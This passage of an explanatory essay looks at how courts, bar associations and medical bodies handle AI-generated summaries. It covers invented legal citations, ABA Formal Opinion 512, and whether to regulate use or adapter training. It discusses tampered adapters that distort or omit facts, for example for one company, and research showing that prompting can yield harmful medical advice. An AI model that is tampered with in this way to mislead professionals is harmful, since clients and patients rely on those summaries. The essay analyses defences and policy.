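- **Lacey v. State Farm.** A retired judge overseeing a dispute about evidence found some of the cited authorities persuasive, then looked them up and discovered that they didn't exist. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000.

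In both cases, false legal text convinced experts for a time, or at least went unnoticed by them. Neither case involved an adapter or a deliberate attempt to plant false authorities, and the texts were legal arguments rather than summaries. The invented authorities were relatively easy to expose once someone looked for them. It is harder to punish a lawyer whose brief cites a real judgment but leaves out its main limitation, since lawyers are allowed to select facts that help their clients.

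Fines may deter lawyers, who also have reputations and licences to protect, but many of the 1,000 or more filings with invented citations came from people representing themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that court guides for these people often don't mention AI. They recommend explaining the risk and possible penalties, and providing a practical way to check citations. They also suggest that courts screen filings automatically on arrival.

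### What professional bodies ask for

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer should verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

This is sensible for unintentional errors, because a tool that often gets contracts wrong should fail the test. It protects less well against tampering, since an adapter might distort only the contracts involving one company. The opinion isn't binding, and state bar associations can adopt different rules.

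Medical guidance also places most of the responsibility on the user. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians remain accountable for care when they use AI. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that gives institutions more of the work. It recommends that hospitals test AI tools locally, monitor them after adoption and report safety problems confidentially. Monitoring is better suited to catching a flawed summariser than asking each doctor to be careful, because a pattern of missing side effects may be visible only across many patients.

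These duties can reduce the harm from tampered models and honest errors when a summary reaches the patient or client through a professional. They don't apply to an anonymous website that publishes false summaries directly to the public.

### Regulating use or adaptation

Most of these rules regulate use. The main argument for this is that the harm comes from what people do with a summary, however they produced it. A court can penalise a false citation without finding out whether it came from an adapter, a prompt or a person. Yang and colleagues found that prompting produced harmful medical recommendations about as well as training did, so a rule that covered only training would leave prompting as an easy alternative.

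Use is also easier to observe than training, because a court receives the filing and a patient receives the letter, while the trainer may be the only person who knows an adapter exists. A ban on training with false summaries would also make it harder to build checkers like MedVAL, which learn from deliberate errors.

Rules about how summarisers are used often take effect only after someone has relied on a false summary. They also make every clinic and law firm responsible for finding a fault that one check of the adapter might have revealed. If 500 clinics download the same tampered summariser, testing it once before release takes far less work than testing it 500 times, and small clinics may not be able to test it at all.

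Testing every adapter would be expensive. Suppose a regulator required two specialists to check 100 summaries, each with 30 statements, before anyone could use an adapter. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, each specialist would need about 72 minutes per summary, so the test would take 240 hours of specialist time. At $100 an hour, it would cost $24,000 for an adapter that might have cost $6 to train. Software could do some of the checking more cheaply, but it would miss many omissions.

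A large hospital group could afford that, but a rural hospital or a legal aid office summarising housing judgments for tenants probably could not, and might fall back on a general chatbot with no testing of its own. Researchers would have trouble too, since they often train many adapters to compare them. Testing all 84 of the Munich team's adapters this way would take over 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A propagandist training a model at home could ignore the rule.

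The European Commission says it set the compute threshold so high to limit the burden on developers. A threshold low enough to cover a harmful summariser would also cover nearly every harmless one, because both take the same amount of computing.

A more practical rule would apply when someone supplies an adapter to others for legal or medical work. It could require the supplier to identify itself, describe the training data and publish test results that cover omissions, but exempt private experiments. Article 50 already applies at the point of supply, but it only requires suppliers to mark the output. A supplier could lie about the tests, but a named company would have something to lose if it lied to hospitals. Free adapters from anonymous uploaders would be the hardest case, though hospitals could refuse to use them.
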